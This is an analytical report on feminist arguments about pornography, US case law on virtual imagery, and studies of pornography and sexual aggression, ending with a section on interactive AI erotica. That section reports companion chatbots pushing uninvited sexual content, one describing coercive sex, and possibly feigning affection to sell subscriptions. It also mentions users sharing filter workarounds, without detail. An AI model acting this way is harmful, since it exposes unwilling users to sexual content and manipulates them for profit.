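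Her argument about silencing relies on the fact that many speech acts succeed only if the hearer recognises what the speaker is trying to do. Philosophers call this recognition uptake.

1. Suppose an actor on stage notices a real fire and shouts a warning, but the audience takes it for part of the play. He has used the right words and meant them, but he hasn't managed to warn anyone.
2. Refusing sex also requires uptake.
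3. Pornography may teach some men that a woman who says "no" is not refusing.
4. When a woman says "no" to such a man, he does not recognise it as a refusal, so she fails to refuse.
5. She has lost the power to do something important with words, although nobody has prevented her from speaking.

This differs from the case of a man who recognises a refusal and ignores it. He commits a grave wrong, but the woman has succeeded in refusing. Langton's argument also changes the free speech debate, because if it is right, protecting the pornographer's speech limits women's speech.

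Daniel Jacobson, in *Freedom of Speech Acts?* (1995), drew an awkward consequence from step 4. If the woman has not refused, the man seems not to have acted against her refusal, which might excuse him. Langton and Jennifer Hornsby replied that a man needs consent, and that failing to refuse is not consent. That seems right, but it does not show how often men misunderstand in this way, or how often pornography is the reason.

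Step 5 of the argument about subordination has a more serious problem. The MIT handout *Langton* identifies pornography's authority as a crucial issue and suggests a comparison with advertising. Advertisers may change what millions of people find attractive without having authority to rule on anything, and pornography could influence men in the same way even while parents, schools and courts contradict it. Antony (2017), in *Be What I Say*, distinguishes authority from power, and she had earlier argued that no illocutionary act can bring about the condition of being subordinated. Parlanti (2021), in *Epistemic Injustice in Political Discourses*, also finds Langton's use of the concept of authority problematic.

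A defender can answer that authority need not be official. A boy might treat older boys as experts on sex although no institution appointed them, and he might treat pornography the same way. The argument then depends on how the audience regards the material, which surveys and experiments would have to test. Finlayson (2014), in *How to Screw Things with Words*, instead wants to keep the insight that one person's speech can affect what another can do with hers, but drop Austin's theory and return to MacKinnon.

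### Eaton's causal version

The philosopher A. W. Eaton argues that pornography causes harm, but she drops the claim that it is itself subordination. She limits her argument to inegalitarian pornography, meaning explicit material that as a whole makes unequal relations between the sexes arousing. This excludes much gay and lesbian pornography and much that women make for women.

Eaton argues that such material attaches sexual pleasure to women's subordination. On this account, people who use it come to find inequality attractive and carry this attitude into the rest of their lives, which makes them more likely to treat women badly. The material would raise the probability of harm, as smoking does. Smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it and some people who have never smoked do.

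The comparison suggests how to test the claim. Eaton complains that both sides have usually discussed exposure as if a person either had it or didn't, when the amount should matter. Researchers should look for a dose-response relationship, in which more exposure goes with more harm, and use egalitarian pornography and erotica as controls. If heavy users of inegalitarian material were no different from people who used the same amount of egalitarian material, that would be strong evidence against her claim. Studies of attitudes and aggression therefore bear far more directly on Eaton's claim than on Langton's account.

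Liao and Protasi (2013), in *The Fictional Character of Pornography*, accept Eaton's general approach but doubt that all unequal depictions work the same way. They treat pornographic works as fictions, since both prompt people to imagine things, and fictions persuade in different ways. They note that the satire *Dr. Strangelove* does not educate its viewers morally in the way that the realistic series *The Wire* does. A story that readers understand as an outlandish fantasy may therefore teach them less about women than one they take to show how people behave. So counting unequal scenes is a poor way to measure exposure to harm, and a classifier that searches for such scenes would have the same weakness.

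### Free expression and feminist erotica

In *Defending Pornography* (1995), Nadine Strossen, then president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that laws against degrading pornography would hurt women, because officials would decide what counted as degrading and use their power against feminists and sexual minorities. In Canada, for example, the Supreme Court adopted a harm-based test for obscenity in 1992, and the police soon used it against a gay and lesbian bookshop in Toronto that sold a lesbian magazine.

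A reviewer for Fairer Disputations, who had long admired MacKinnon, found Strossen uncharitable and thought her argument was really about free speech and could be made against any form of censorship. The second criticism is partly fair. Strossen gives reasons not to trust the state with the power to ban, and someone could accept all of them and still believe that inegalitarian pornography harms women. But the Canadian case shows that a ban can hurt the people it is supposed to help, which matters to feminists in particular.

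Other critics think that the feminist case against pornography rests on too narrow an idea of good sex. Koppelman (2013), in *Another Solipsism*, argues that Langton's ideal of sexuality defeats itself by reproducing the isolation it condemns, and he prefers forms of feminism friendlier to pornography. Drabek (2016), in *Pornographic Subordination and Feminism*, suggests that pornography can counteract other pornography, since the feedback loop that spreads subordinating ideas might also spread better ones. Eaton herself later hoped that feminist pornography could shift people's tastes towards equality. An essay on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog objects that this hope rests on a misunderstanding of the conditions in which people consume pornography. Feminist pornography would also need a large audience to have much effect, and The 19th (2025) reports that independent queer studios are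 struggling to survive, as their customers have little to spend, payment companies freeze their accounts, and age-checking software adds new bills.

AI could help here because it can write for tastes too unusual to support a studio, although it might also take studios' remaining customers. But readers don't always ask for equality. Many romances have a domineering hero, and a woman who requests one may get a story that fits the Indianapolis definition. The drafters partly allowed for this by giving sellers a complete defence if a work met the definition only because it showed women as objects of domination or in postures of submission. The defence would not have covered scenes in which the heroine enjoyed being hurt.

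### When a text has only one reader

Langton and MacKinnon wrote about films and magazines, which reach many people in identical copies, whereas an AI story is usually read only by the person who requested it.

MacKinnon objected to a social practice, so her argument applies to a man who reads sexually explicit AI text in private only as one of many such readers. Private acts can add up to a social practice, as in Robert George's comparison with drug use, even if no two men read the same text. But because the argument depends on many readers together, it is hard to say how much any one of them contributes.

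Langton's argument that pornography subordinates women applies least well here. Saul (2006), in *Pornography, Speech Acts and Context*, argues that what a speech act does depends on its context, and that Langton's defence of MacKinnon loses much of its plausibility once she takes this into account. The same recording might subordinate women when a manager shows it to his staff but not when a scholar studies it. Friedrich (2020) defends Langton with an account of recorded speech acts. He worries that producers become harder to hold responsible if only each act of consumption, and not the content itself, can subordinate. But a story written on request for one person has only one context. The reader also chose what it would say about women, so he has little reason to treat it as authoritative. He might defer to the system more if he also relied on it for facts about sex.

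The silencing argument applies better to private stories, because one man's misunderstanding of a woman's refusal is enough to silence her. If the stories taught a reader that "no" means something else, he could misunderstand a woman he met afterwards, even though he had read them in private. The argument depends on whether the stories do teach him that, so in practice it is close to Eaton's.

Eaton's version applies unchanged to private reading, because it concerns the reader's desires and how he then behaves, neither of which requires a second reader or a human author. A single story would be a very small dose, while several hours a week of inegalitarian roleplay would be a much larger one. If Eaton is right, the risk to other people should rise with the dose.

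### How American courts have treated indirect harm

In *Hudnut*, Easterbrook accepted that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate it, with results ranging from lower pay to rape. He explained in a footnote that the studies conflicted and that he was deferring to the legislature on a disputed question of fact. His colleague Judge Luther Swygert thought the court did not need to make such broad claims about how people are conditioned.

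Easterbrook nevertheless concluded that the harm only showed pornography's power as speech. He reasoned that all these effects pass through people's minds, as do those of religion, racist speeches and television, so if influence on attitudes justified a ban, the government could censor almost anything. He also objected that the ordinance discriminated by viewpoint, because it allowed explicit works that showed women as equals but banned those that showed them as submissive, however great their literary value. American obscenity law, by contrast, judges a work as a whole, by whether it appeals to prurient interest, is patently offensive and lacks serious value.

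He accepted that a state might let the victim of an assault recover damages if the attack followed directly from someone's speech and the speaker intended harm, but he doubted that many plaintiffs could prove this. The Supreme Court summarily affirmed the decision in 1986, according to Media Coalition.

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to images that only appeared to show minors, including computer-generated ones. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court had held that states could ban such material when it involved real children, because each image was a record of abuse whose circulation hurt the child again, and because the trade gave people a financial motive for further abuse. Both reasons concerned how people had made the material, not what it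 expressed. The Court held that *Ferber* did not cover virtual images because the images recorded no crime and their production created no victim.

The government argued further that offenders could use virtual images to entice children or might be encouraged by them to commit abuse. The Court called this causal link "contingent and indirect", and held that a mere tendency to encourage crime does not justify banning speech. The government also claimed that virtual images sustained the market for real ones. The Court thought they were more likely to replace real ones, because few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children if computer images would do. It also held that the government could not ban lawful images just because investigators found them hard to tell from unlawful ones.

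Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law that covers obscene depictions of minors even if the child does not exist. Courts have largely upheld it. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit affirmed a conviction for receiving such images because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children are real or fictional. Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the case (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

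Possession at home is different because of *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for keeping obscene material in his own house. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied this rule to AI-generated images that depicted no actual child (opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). The judges said they had misgivings but were bound by *Stanley* and *Ashcroft*. The Supreme Court had left the government free to show a stronger and more direct connection between virtual images and abuse. But the government mostly repeated its arguments from 2002, and the judges found the research inconclusive. Their ruling did not affect the production and distribution charges. Two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for new guidance because such images are now nearly indistinguishable from photographs.

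The child-protection group PACT wants the Court to reconsider for another reason. Its *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026) argues that an AI image depends on existing images, because the model learned from them. The argument has force if those images include records of real abuse, since *Ferber* was concerned with the further harm that circulating such records does to the children in them. Otherwise, it adds nothing to the arguments that the Court rejected in 2002.

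*Hudnut* remains the leading decision on whether harm to women as a group can justify a ban on erotica about adults. Most such stories are probably not obscene. If a court did find one obscene, the reader could still keep it at home under *Stanley*, but that right does not include a right to have someone else supply it, according to LAW.co's text of the *Anderegg* opinion. A company that sent the reader the story from its servers would need a different defense.

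## Evidence on pornography, sexual violence and relationships

Eaton's causal argument and Dworkin's exception for pornography that increases violent crime both depend on whether people who use pornography go on to treat others worse. Psychologists, criminologists and economists have studied this question since the 1970s. Nearly all of them looked at photographs and film, so their results apply to AI erotica only by analogy.

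### How pornography might change behaviour

One possibility is that people learn sexual scripts from pornography, meaning expectations about how an encounter will go, such as who starts it and what hesitation means. *Links of Perceived Pornography Realism with Sexual Aggression*, a study of German university students, notes that young people often turn to pornography for information about sex. It also cites a content analysis of 50 of the top-selling and most-rented videos of 2004 and 2005, in which 88 percent of scenes showed physical aggression. That count includes spanking, and researchers in this field often don't separate consensual roughness from assault. If viewers copy such scripts, harm should rise with exposure and be worse among those who think pornography is realistic.

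Neil Malamuth, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks the effect of pornography depends on the man. His confluence model starts from two traits: hostile masculinity (distrust of women mixed with a wish to dominate them) and an impersonal approach to sex (a taste for many partners without attachment). Men with both traits are the most likely to be sexually aggressive. *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression* treats pornography as a secondary risk factor that adds to the danger these traits already create. Malamuth, Addison and Koss (2000) found in *Pornography and sexual aggression* that the link between the two was strongest for violent material and for men already at high risk. They suggest that relatively aggressive men interpret the same pornography differently from other men.

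Pornography might also prevent some assaults. Kendall (2007), in *Pornography, Rape, and the Internet*, explains this in economic terms, using a theory from the American judge Richard Posner. Two goods are complements if having more of one makes people want more of the other, and substitutes if it makes them want less. Pornography would be a complement to rape if it aroused men who then went looking for a victim. But many people who seek it out are already aroused and use it to masturbate. If even a few men do this instead of committing an assault, pornography is to that extent a substitute.

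Finally, pornography may have no effect. A man with a strong sex drive or a hostile personality may watch more pornography and also behave worse towards women, without one causing the other. *The Role of Pornography Use in Intimate Partner Violence in Different-Sex Couples* describes a study in which sex drive accounted for effects that earlier researchers had attributed to pornography.

| Account | Whose behaviour changes | Sex crime when access grows |
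|---|---|---|
| Learned scripts | Regular users become more aggressive, especially with violent or realistic material | Rises |
| Confluence model | A minority of hostile, sexually detached men become more aggressive | Rises a little |
| Substitution | Some men who would have offended do not | Falls |
| Common cause | Nobody's | Stays the same |

More than one of these accounts could be true. If pornography led a few hostile men to attack women and kept a similar number of other men from doing so, the national crime rate would hardly change, even though some women would be attacked because of it and others would be spared.

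### Laboratory experiments

Experiments can show cause because researchers randomly assign what each participant watches. In a well-known experiment that Edward Donnerstein and Leonard Berkowitz published in 1981, a confederate first angered male students. The students then watched a neutral film, a non-violent sexual film or one of two versions of a sexually violent film, and afterwards could give the confederate what they believed were electric shocks. Men who had been angered by a woman chose stronger shocks for her if they had seen a sexually violent film. In a second experiment, nobody angered the men beforehand, and only the version in which the victim seemed to end up enjoying the assault had this effect. Both results fit the confluence model fairly well, because the violent films most affected men who were already angry.

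Mike Allen and colleagues pooled about thirty such experiments in 1995 and found that violent sexual material increased aggression the most, non-violent sexual material increased it less, and pictures of simple nudity reduced it. Kendall describes the effects of violent material in this literature as small, but generally towards more aggressive behaviour and greater acceptance of stereotypes about rape. Attitudes and aggression don't always change in the same direction. Dolf Zillmann and Jennings Bryant found that people who had watched pornography wanted lighter punishments for rapists, but they also reported experiments in which exposure left aggression unchanged or lowered it.

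None of these experiments could measure sexual assault, and a shock given to a stranger with a professor's apparent approval is a poor substitute measure. Kendall adds that subjects can rarely have any sexual release in the laboratory, so the experiments cannot detect substitution even if it is common outside. The subjects also differ from ordinary users, because most are students who were not looking for pornography when the researcher showed it to them, and men who dislike it tend to drop out. The experiments do show that a sexually violent film can make some men more aggressive for about an hour, but they are weak evidence of how the same men will behave a month later.

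### Why two meta-analyses of the same question disagree

*A meta-analysis of pornography consumption and actual acts of sexual aggression* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) averaged the results of 22 studies from seven countries. It included only surveys in which people in the general population reported what they had done, and excluded measures of attitudes or of electric shocks given in laboratory experiments. People who used more pornography reported more sexual aggression. This held for men and women, inside and outside the United States, and in both one-time surveys and surveys that followed people over time. The link was stronger for verbal aggression, such as pressuring someone into sex, than for physical force. The researchers cautiously suggested that violent content may strengthen the link.

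Four years later, Ferguson and Hartley came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, which examined more than 50 studies going back to the 1970s, including surveys, experiments and studies of whole populations. They found no evidence that non-violent pornography was linked to sexual aggression, and studies that followed people over time gave especially weak support for a link. Violent pornography did correlate weakly with aggression, but the data could not show whether it made men aggressive or aggressive men preferred it. A press release from Hartley's university (UTSA, 2020) oversimplified the result, reporting no connection between pornography and sexual violence.

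Researchers disagree partly because they rely on different kinds of studies. General surveys are suited to testing whether people who use pornography commit more sexual aggression, and experiments with shocks are irrelevant to that question. Surveys are weak evidence on whether pornography causes the aggression, and an experiment may be better for that, even an artificial one. Of the three kinds of evidence, only national crime figures can reflect substitution.

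A harder dispute is about which statistical controls to use. If hostile men watch more pornography and are also more coercive, a raw correlation will exaggerate pornography's effect, and a fair comparison would be between users and equally hostile non-users. But if pornography makes men hostile, and their hostility then makes them coercive, adjusting for hostility removes the effect the researcher is looking for. Someone who believes in a common cause will therefore want many controls, while someone who believes in learned scripts will suspect that some of those controls are themselves effects of pornography. A survey that questions each man once can't show which of them is right.

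Ferguson and Hartley also rated the studies' methods and found that the better studies tended to give less evidence of a link. Studies with citation bias, whose authors cited mostly work that agreed with them, reported larger effects. This is a reason to adjust the published average downwards, although the size of the correction is unknown. The two reviewers had expectations of their own, since they had already argued in *The pleasure is momentary…the expense damnable* (2009) that it was time to discard the hypothesis that pornography increases sexual assault.

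The two teams' findings differ less than their conclusions do. Both found a more troubling pattern for violent material than for pornography in general, and neither could show that the pornography use came first. A British literature review, *The Relationship between Pornography use and Harmful Sexual Attitudes and Behaviours*, also treats pornography as one factor among several and does not claim a direct causal link. It cites a finding that past use was associated with hostile sexism among people low in agreeableness, a personality trait that includes warmth and concern for others. If the effects are concentrated in such people, an average across all users will understate the danger from them and overstate it for everyone else.

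Newer studies continue to test this idea. According to *The Role of Pornography Use in Intimate Partner Violence*, a later study by Malamuth of 1,148 male American students found that use of extreme pornography predicted sexual violence through hostile masculinity, but that pornography use did not alter the link between impersonal sex and aggression. These results support half of the model. *The relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men*, a recent publication of the Australian Institute of Criminology, finds that both traits play a role, with their importance varying from man to man. It still relies on men's self-reports, and the direction of the links it describes comes from the theory.

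### What a small correlation implies

People on both sides of this debate quote correlations without explaining what their size means. Burnay, Kepes and Bushman (2022), in *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media on aggression-related thoughts, feelings, attitudes*, pooled 166 studies and found an average correlation of 0.16. A correlation of 0 means two measures have no linear relation, and 1 means each predicts the other perfectly.

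The square of a correlation is the share of variance, or differences between people, that two measures have in common. Here 0.16 squared is 0.0256, so predicting people's aggression scores from their exposure alone would account for about 2.6 percent of the variance in those scores. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how aggressive a particular person is from their exposure.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the effect on a population must be tiny as well. Take an invented population of 1,000 men, of whom half are heavy users and half light users, and suppose that 50 of the 1,000 have committed an act of sexual aggression. When both measures are simple yes-or-no facts like these, the correlation is

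*r* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × √[*h*(1 − *h*) / *a*(1 − *a*)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of aggressors among heavy and light users, *h* is the share of heavy users in the population (0.5), and *a* is the share of aggressors (0.05). The square root comes to about 2.3. A correlation of 0.16 therefore means a gap of about 7 percentage points, which is roughly 42 aggressors among the 500 heavy users and 8 among the 500 light users.

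Heavy users in this example are about five times as likely as light users to be aggressors, yet 458 of the 500 heavy users are not. The correlation of 0.16 doesn't show how much of that gap pornography causes. If it caused the entire gap, reducing heavy users' consumption to the light users' level would cut the number of aggressors from 50 to 16, but if it caused none of it, the same reduction would have no effect.

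A common cause can easily produce a correlation of this size. If a trait such as hostility correlates at 0.4 with both pornography use and aggression, then in a simple linear model it will create a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 between them, even if neither affects the other.

The figure of 0.16 is also not an estimate for sexual assault. Burnay and colleagues averaged over thoughts, feelings, attitudes and behaviour, and their sexualised media included non-pornographic television and video games.

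### Following people over time

A longitudinal study questions the same people more than once. If pornography use in one year predicts aggression in a later year, even among people who were equally aggressive at the start, then the aggression can't have caused the earlier use. But both could still have a common cause that the researchers didn't measure, or one that leads to pornography use first and aggression later.

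Michele Ybarra and colleagues (2011) followed 1,588 young Americans, aged 10 to 15 at the start, for about three years. Those who had deliberately looked at violent sexual material had almost six times the odds of reporting sexually aggressive behaviour, after adjustment for other characteristics. For non-violent material the difference was much smaller and could have been chance. A general common cause, such as a strong sex drive, would not easily explain this contrast, because it should raise the use of both kinds. A specific interest in coercion could still explain it, though, and few of the children reported any aggression, so the result depends heavily on a few answers.

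Taylor Kohut and colleagues (2021) tested the confluence model on two groups of Croatian boys and found little support for it. Studies like this are much of the reason long-term effects remain uncertain. Wright and colleagues did find an association in the longitudinal surveys they pooled, but *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression* points out that it was weaker than in the one-off surveys. This could be because a common cause inflated the one-off results, because the effect was real but faded between interviews, or because the interviews missed men who had dropped out.

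All this work shares a weakness, which is that most surveys measure how often people use pornography but record little about what they watch. *Pornography Violence Exposure Scale* argues that the presence of violence or coercion needs its own measure. Without one, a man who watches affectionate couples every night counts as more exposed than a man who watches simulated rape once a week. Men like the first would lower the average effect found among frequent users, and Eaton's claim, which is only about inegalitarian material, would look weaker than it is.

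### When law or technology changes access

Population studies compare recorded crime before and after pornography suddenly became easier to get, without asking individuals about their viewing habits.

Pornography became much easier to buy in Denmark from about 1965, and parliament lifted the ban on written material in 1967 and on pictures in 1969. The Danish researcher Berl Kutchinsky found that rape did not increase afterwards and that some other sexual offences declined. He later compared Denmark with Sweden, West Germany and the United States, and found no rise in sex crime in any of the four countries that he could connect with the new material. However, the declines may reflect changes in reporting, because people in a more permissive country may stop calling the police about offences such as voyeurism even if these are as common as before.

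The change was more abrupt in Czechoslovakia, where the communist government banned even nude pictures. After the revolution of late 1989, explicit magazines became widely available, and sales exceeded four million copies in 1995. Apart from a brief rise just after the revolution, police in the Czech lands continued to record about 500 to 750 rapes a year, even though the male population had grown and a legal change in 2000 widened the definition of rape. Recorded murder, assault and robbery rose sharply over the same period. Recorded sexual abuse of children dropped immediately, climbed to peaks in 1995 and 1998, and then fell again.

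These figures are strong evidence against the view that legalizing pornography must cause a large rise in rape, but much weaker evidence for substitution. A revolution changes policing, the economy, family life and people's willingness to report crimes all at once, and the figures can't show what would have happened if the revolution had come without legal pornography. Child abuse had also begun to fall years before 1989. Those who favour substitution attribute the peaks of the 1990s to a campaign against child prostitution, and they may be right. But if the falls count as evidence for the theory and every rise is given a special explanation, the theory is not being tested very hard.

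Kendall improved on this by comparing places that changed at different speeds. Between 1998 and 2003, the share of American households with internet access rose from 29 to 60 percent, but it grew far faster in North Dakota than in New Mexico. He first divided the states into fast and slow adopters. From 1995 to 2003, reported rape fell by 4.7 cases per 100,000 people in the fast group and by 2.5 in the slow group. The two groups had followed similar trends over the previous five years. He then compared each state with itself over time, removed the changes common to all states in a given year, and controlled for factors such as age, income, policing, alcohol and computer ownership. An increase of ten percentage points in home internet access was associated with about 7.3 percent fewer reported rapes.

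Other things besides pornography may have changed in the states where internet access spread quickly, so Kendall looked for other patterns that would be expected if pornography were a substitute for rape. He found no comparable effect on 25 other crimes, except prostitution, which pornography might also replace. The effect on rape was concentrated among offenders aged 15 to 19, who mostly lived with their parents and whose private access to pornography had changed the most. It was also largest in states with many young men for each young woman. These patterns are a better test than a single trend because a rival explanation would have to fit all of them.

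Kendall measured internet access, however, not what people watched, and the internet also gave teenage boys games, chat rooms and other reasons to stay indoors. He relied on rapes reported to the police, but 58 percent go unreported according to the official survey he cites. He could also detect only effects that appeared within a year, so he would have missed a slow change in attitudes. The estimate is large enough to be a little suspicious, since applying it to the full 31-point national increase in internet access implies that the internet prevented about a fifth of reported rapes.

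Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2012), in *Broadband Internet*, found the reverse in Norway, where more internet use led to substantially more reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes. Their study, published in a leading economics journal the following year, used a public programme that rolled out broadband between 2000 and 2008. Because funding was limited, some places got access earlier than others, for reasons that presumably had nothing to do with crime. Economists call such a source of variation an instrument. They use it to isolate the internet use that came from the programme from the use that came from what the residents were like.

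The researchers considered three explanations:

- Victims may have become more likely to report crimes.
- The internet may have brought potential offenders and victims into contact, for example through dating sites.
- It may have made some people more inclined to offend, possibly because they watched more pornography.

The researchers found no sign that changes in reporting explained the rise, and the increase in convictions suggests that weaker complaints were not the only cause. They concluded that broadband had a positive and non-negligible direct effect on people's inclination to commit sex crimes. The link to pornography is their conjecture. This kind of instrument can separate the effect of broadband from the effect of living in a wealthy or crime-prone town, but it can't separate the effects of different uses of broadband.

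A third result comes from Germany, where *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder* (Nolte, 2017) found less recorded child sexual abuse with broadband, and so fewer recorded sex crimes overall. It found no effect on rape, for which it had data from only two of its four federal states. The study compared 6,253 municipalities before and after broadband, using the layout of the telephone network. Engineers had designed the network in the 1960s, when a home's distance from the nearest distribution frame didn't affect call quality. Forty years later, homes more than 4,200 metres away couldn't get broadband without expensive new works. A later version, *The internet effects on sex crime offenses*, again reports substitution and rules out changes in reporting or in contact between offenders and victims as the explanation.

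Nolte's estimate deserves some caution because it can't hold across the full expansion of broadband. Each additional percentage point of availability was associated with 0.059 fewer recorded cases of child abuse per 10,000 people. The rate before broadband was about one case per 10,000, so a ten-point increase would have removed over half of the cases, and average availability rose by 84 points. The estimate may reflect something particular to places near the 4,200-metre limit, or noise in small municipalities where one case changes the rate a lot. Nolte also found that recorded offences involving illegal pornography rose with broadband. Even if users of that material were not abusing children at home, other children had been abused to produce it.

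The American study found a fall in rape, the Norwegian study a rise and the German study no change. The Norwegian and German designs are more convincing because a shortage of public money and the location of an old telephone exchange are closer to chance than the speed at which an American state goes online. Their results still differ, which could reflect differences in dating habits, policing or what people did with a faster connection, but no one has measured enough of these to say. A large effect in either direction, common to all rich countries, would probably have been detected by now. There could still be a small effect, or a serious one in a small group of men.

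### Partners and relationships

Apart from the user, a partner is the person most likely to be affected by pornography use, and can be hurt in ways other than assault. Paul Wright and colleagues (2017) combined 50 studies of pornography and satisfaction. Men who used more pornography were less satisfied with their relationships and sex lives, but there was no significant link for women. Pornography use was unrelated to how satisfied people were with themselves.

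The direction of causation is again hard to establish, perhaps harder than it was for violence. Couples may watch more pornography because they have stopped having sex. Samuel Perry and Cyrus Schleifer (2018) used repeated interviews with married Americans and found that about 11 percent of those who began using pornography between two interviews had divorced by the next one, compared with 6 percent of the others. This order of events suggests that pornography may contribute to divorce, but people who start watching it during a marriage may do so when the marriage is already failing.

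Experiments could settle the direction of causation, but an early result that seemed to do so has not been reproduced. In 1989 Douglas Kenrick and colleagues reported that men who had looked at magazine centrefolds rated themselves as less in love with their wives, and textbooks repeated the finding for decades. Rhonda Balzarini and colleagues (2017) tried three times to reproduce it, with larger samples and a preregistered analysis plan, and did not find the effect. At least this immediate form of harm, in which men value a partner less after comparing her with a picture, now looks doubtful.

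The partner's view of the habit probably matters as well. A woman who regards her husband's pornography as a betrayal may be hurt by discovering it, even if it hasn't changed how he treats her. Another woman may watch it with her husband, so averaging across the two couples reveals little about either. The first woman's hurt arises from the couple's shared understanding of what they owe each other, which makes it a better candidate for a real external effect than the disapproval of strangers. The people in these studies watched non-interactive films, so the added effect of compulsive use or attachment to a responsive AI partner is a separate question.

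### Written and synthetic material

Some older experiments used stories. In 1985 Malamuth and James Check had male students listen to recorded accounts of sexual encounters, with no pictures or performers. Men who heard an account in which a rape victim became aroused were more likely to believe afterwards that real women would react the same way, especially if they had earlier shown some inclination towards sexual aggression. This evidence suggests that erotica can give some listeners the misunderstanding that worried Langton, at least for a short time. The researchers measured the men's beliefs, not their later behaviour.

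Drawn pornography is another partial test, because it too involves no performers and nobody mistakes it for a recording. *The Mediating Role of Rape Myths* examines college students who use hentai, sexually explicit material in the style of Japanese comics and cartoons. It treats belief in rape myths, such as the idea that victims invite assault, as a possible link between using such material and using aggressive tactics to get sex. As is usual in such surveys, the students chose what to look at, which makes it hard to tell whether the material influenced them. Still, the fact that a picture is obviously unreal does not show that it is harmless.

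The learned-scripts account suggests, as Liao and Protasi did, that people learn less from an outlandish fantasy than from realistic material. If a film of two real people has an effect, AI video that looks like it should have much the same effect, and people might learn as much from a believable story about two colleagues as from a video. Under the confluence model, realism matters less than whether the material is violent and the existing dispositions of the viewer or reader.

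The evidence for substitution applies least well to AI material. Danish legalisation and the early internet gave people who had little pornography access to a great deal. An adult who asks an assistant for an erotic story today already has access to more free pornography than he could watch in a lifetime, so the story adds little. If a provider refuses, he can quickly find something else to read or watch. Any effect on crime, good or bad, must come from what is different about AI material, such as its ability to supply scenarios too unusual or violent to find easily elsewhere.

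Exposure should at least be easier to measure than it is in surveys. A chatbot service has a record of every story a man requested, its length and how violent it was. With his consent, researchers could match that record to questionnaires that he and his partner answer repeatedly, and make the comparison Eaton asked for between inegalitarian material and other erotica.

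## Whether interactive erotica differs from static pornography

Static pornography, such as a film or a photograph, stays the same whatever the viewer does. In interactive erotica, the user writes part of the scene. The system replies, adapts to the user's tastes, remembers earlier conversations, plays the role of a partner, rarely refuses and never runs out of material. Each of these features could make interactive erotica either more harmful or less harmful than a film.

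### Replies, personal tastes and memory

Because the system replies, the user has to decide what to say next. If people learn sexual scripts from pornography, they may learn them faster by acting them out than by watching. But practicing can also be useful, for example to someone who finds it hard to tell a partner what he dislikes. Kieserman and colleagues quote a Character.AI user who replayed in chats situations that had set off mental-health episodes, because nobody could get hurt there.

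A chatbot can cater to very rare tastes, so someone with an unusual but harmless interest can explore it without pressing a reluctant partner to join in. Someone aroused by coercion can also get what he wants without relying on anyone else to have made it, and under Malamuth's confluence model he is the sort of user to worry about. A chatbot that suits a user perfectly could also make human partners disappointing by comparison. One Reddit user in the Character.AI study expected never to find a partner as perfect as their chatbot.

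A character that remembers a user's bad week gives him a reason to return to it rather than try another. This may comfort him, but it also makes leaving harder. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) examines a Reddit community for Replika users, where 866 records concerned broken continuity and the word "reset" appeared 315 times. When an update in December 2020 wiped the companions' history, users grieved. Memory could also prevent some harm, since a system that remembers a limit the user set last week can keep to it.

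### A partner who rarely refuses

A system that plays a partner can give a lonely person affection or replace people who might have given it. The user's original purpose is a poor predictor of which will happen. *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* notes that some people who come for erotica stay for something more like companionship. It quotes one user who began a sexual roleplay and ended up with a touching platonic story. A provider that permits erotica may therefore have to deal with attachments that neither it nor the user planned.

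Unlike a human partner, who is sometimes tired or uninterested, a chatbot character usually agrees, and if it doesn't, the user can request another reply until it does. Someone who does this every night might get worse at accepting a refusal, which would make Langton's silencing argument more pressing for chatbots than for films. A character that sometimes declines could have the opposite effect if its refusal stands in the story. A safety refusal can't have that effect, because it interrupts the story and the user learns only about the company's rules. Nobody seems to have measured any of these effects.

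The most popular characters on Character.AI mostly don't fit the obvious fear of a man practising domination on a compliant woman. Kieserman and colleagues examined the descriptions of 1,468 of these characters. Of those descriptions, 63 percent set up an intimate relationship, 26 percent involved unequal power and 22 percent involved violence or abuse. Among those that specified a gender, 87 percent included at least one man. The character often held the power, for example as a mafia boss with the user as his debtor, or an employer with the user as his assistant. Where there was violence, the character was more often violent towards the user than the reverse.

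This looks more like the readership of dark romance novels than the audience of the films in Donnerstein's experiments. If users learn anything harmful from the stories, they may be the ones most at risk, because they could come to find a jealous or violent partner attractive. One description presents an abusive man who hates the user, then invites the user to make him fall in love. But the researchers studied only public characters. A man who wanted a character to dominate could create a private one, which would not appear in these figures.

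Sometimes the user has not agreed to sexual content. People can avoid a pornographic film, but someone who starts a friendly conversation with a chatbot can't know that it will turn sexual. Some Character.AI users complained that bots pushed unrelated roleplay towards romance, including stories about family life. One user complimented a character once and received a marriage proposal, and another warned fellow users after a bot described coercive sex. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), which examines users' complaints about Replika, also reports frequent uninvited sexual behaviour. Some of those users thought the affection was meant to make them buy the premium plan.

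On the Character.AI forums, complaints of too little sexual content were far more common than complaints of too much. New filters cut off replies halfway through, and one user said that even cuddling and kissing triggered them. Users shared ways around the filters. The imbalance reflects the filters at least as much as demand, because the company had been tightening its rules and satisfied users had less reason to post. Still, the complaints show that a single setting for everyone allows too much sexual content for some users and too little for others. Letting users choose in advance whether a character may become sexual would prevent many complaints of both kinds.

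### Compulsive use

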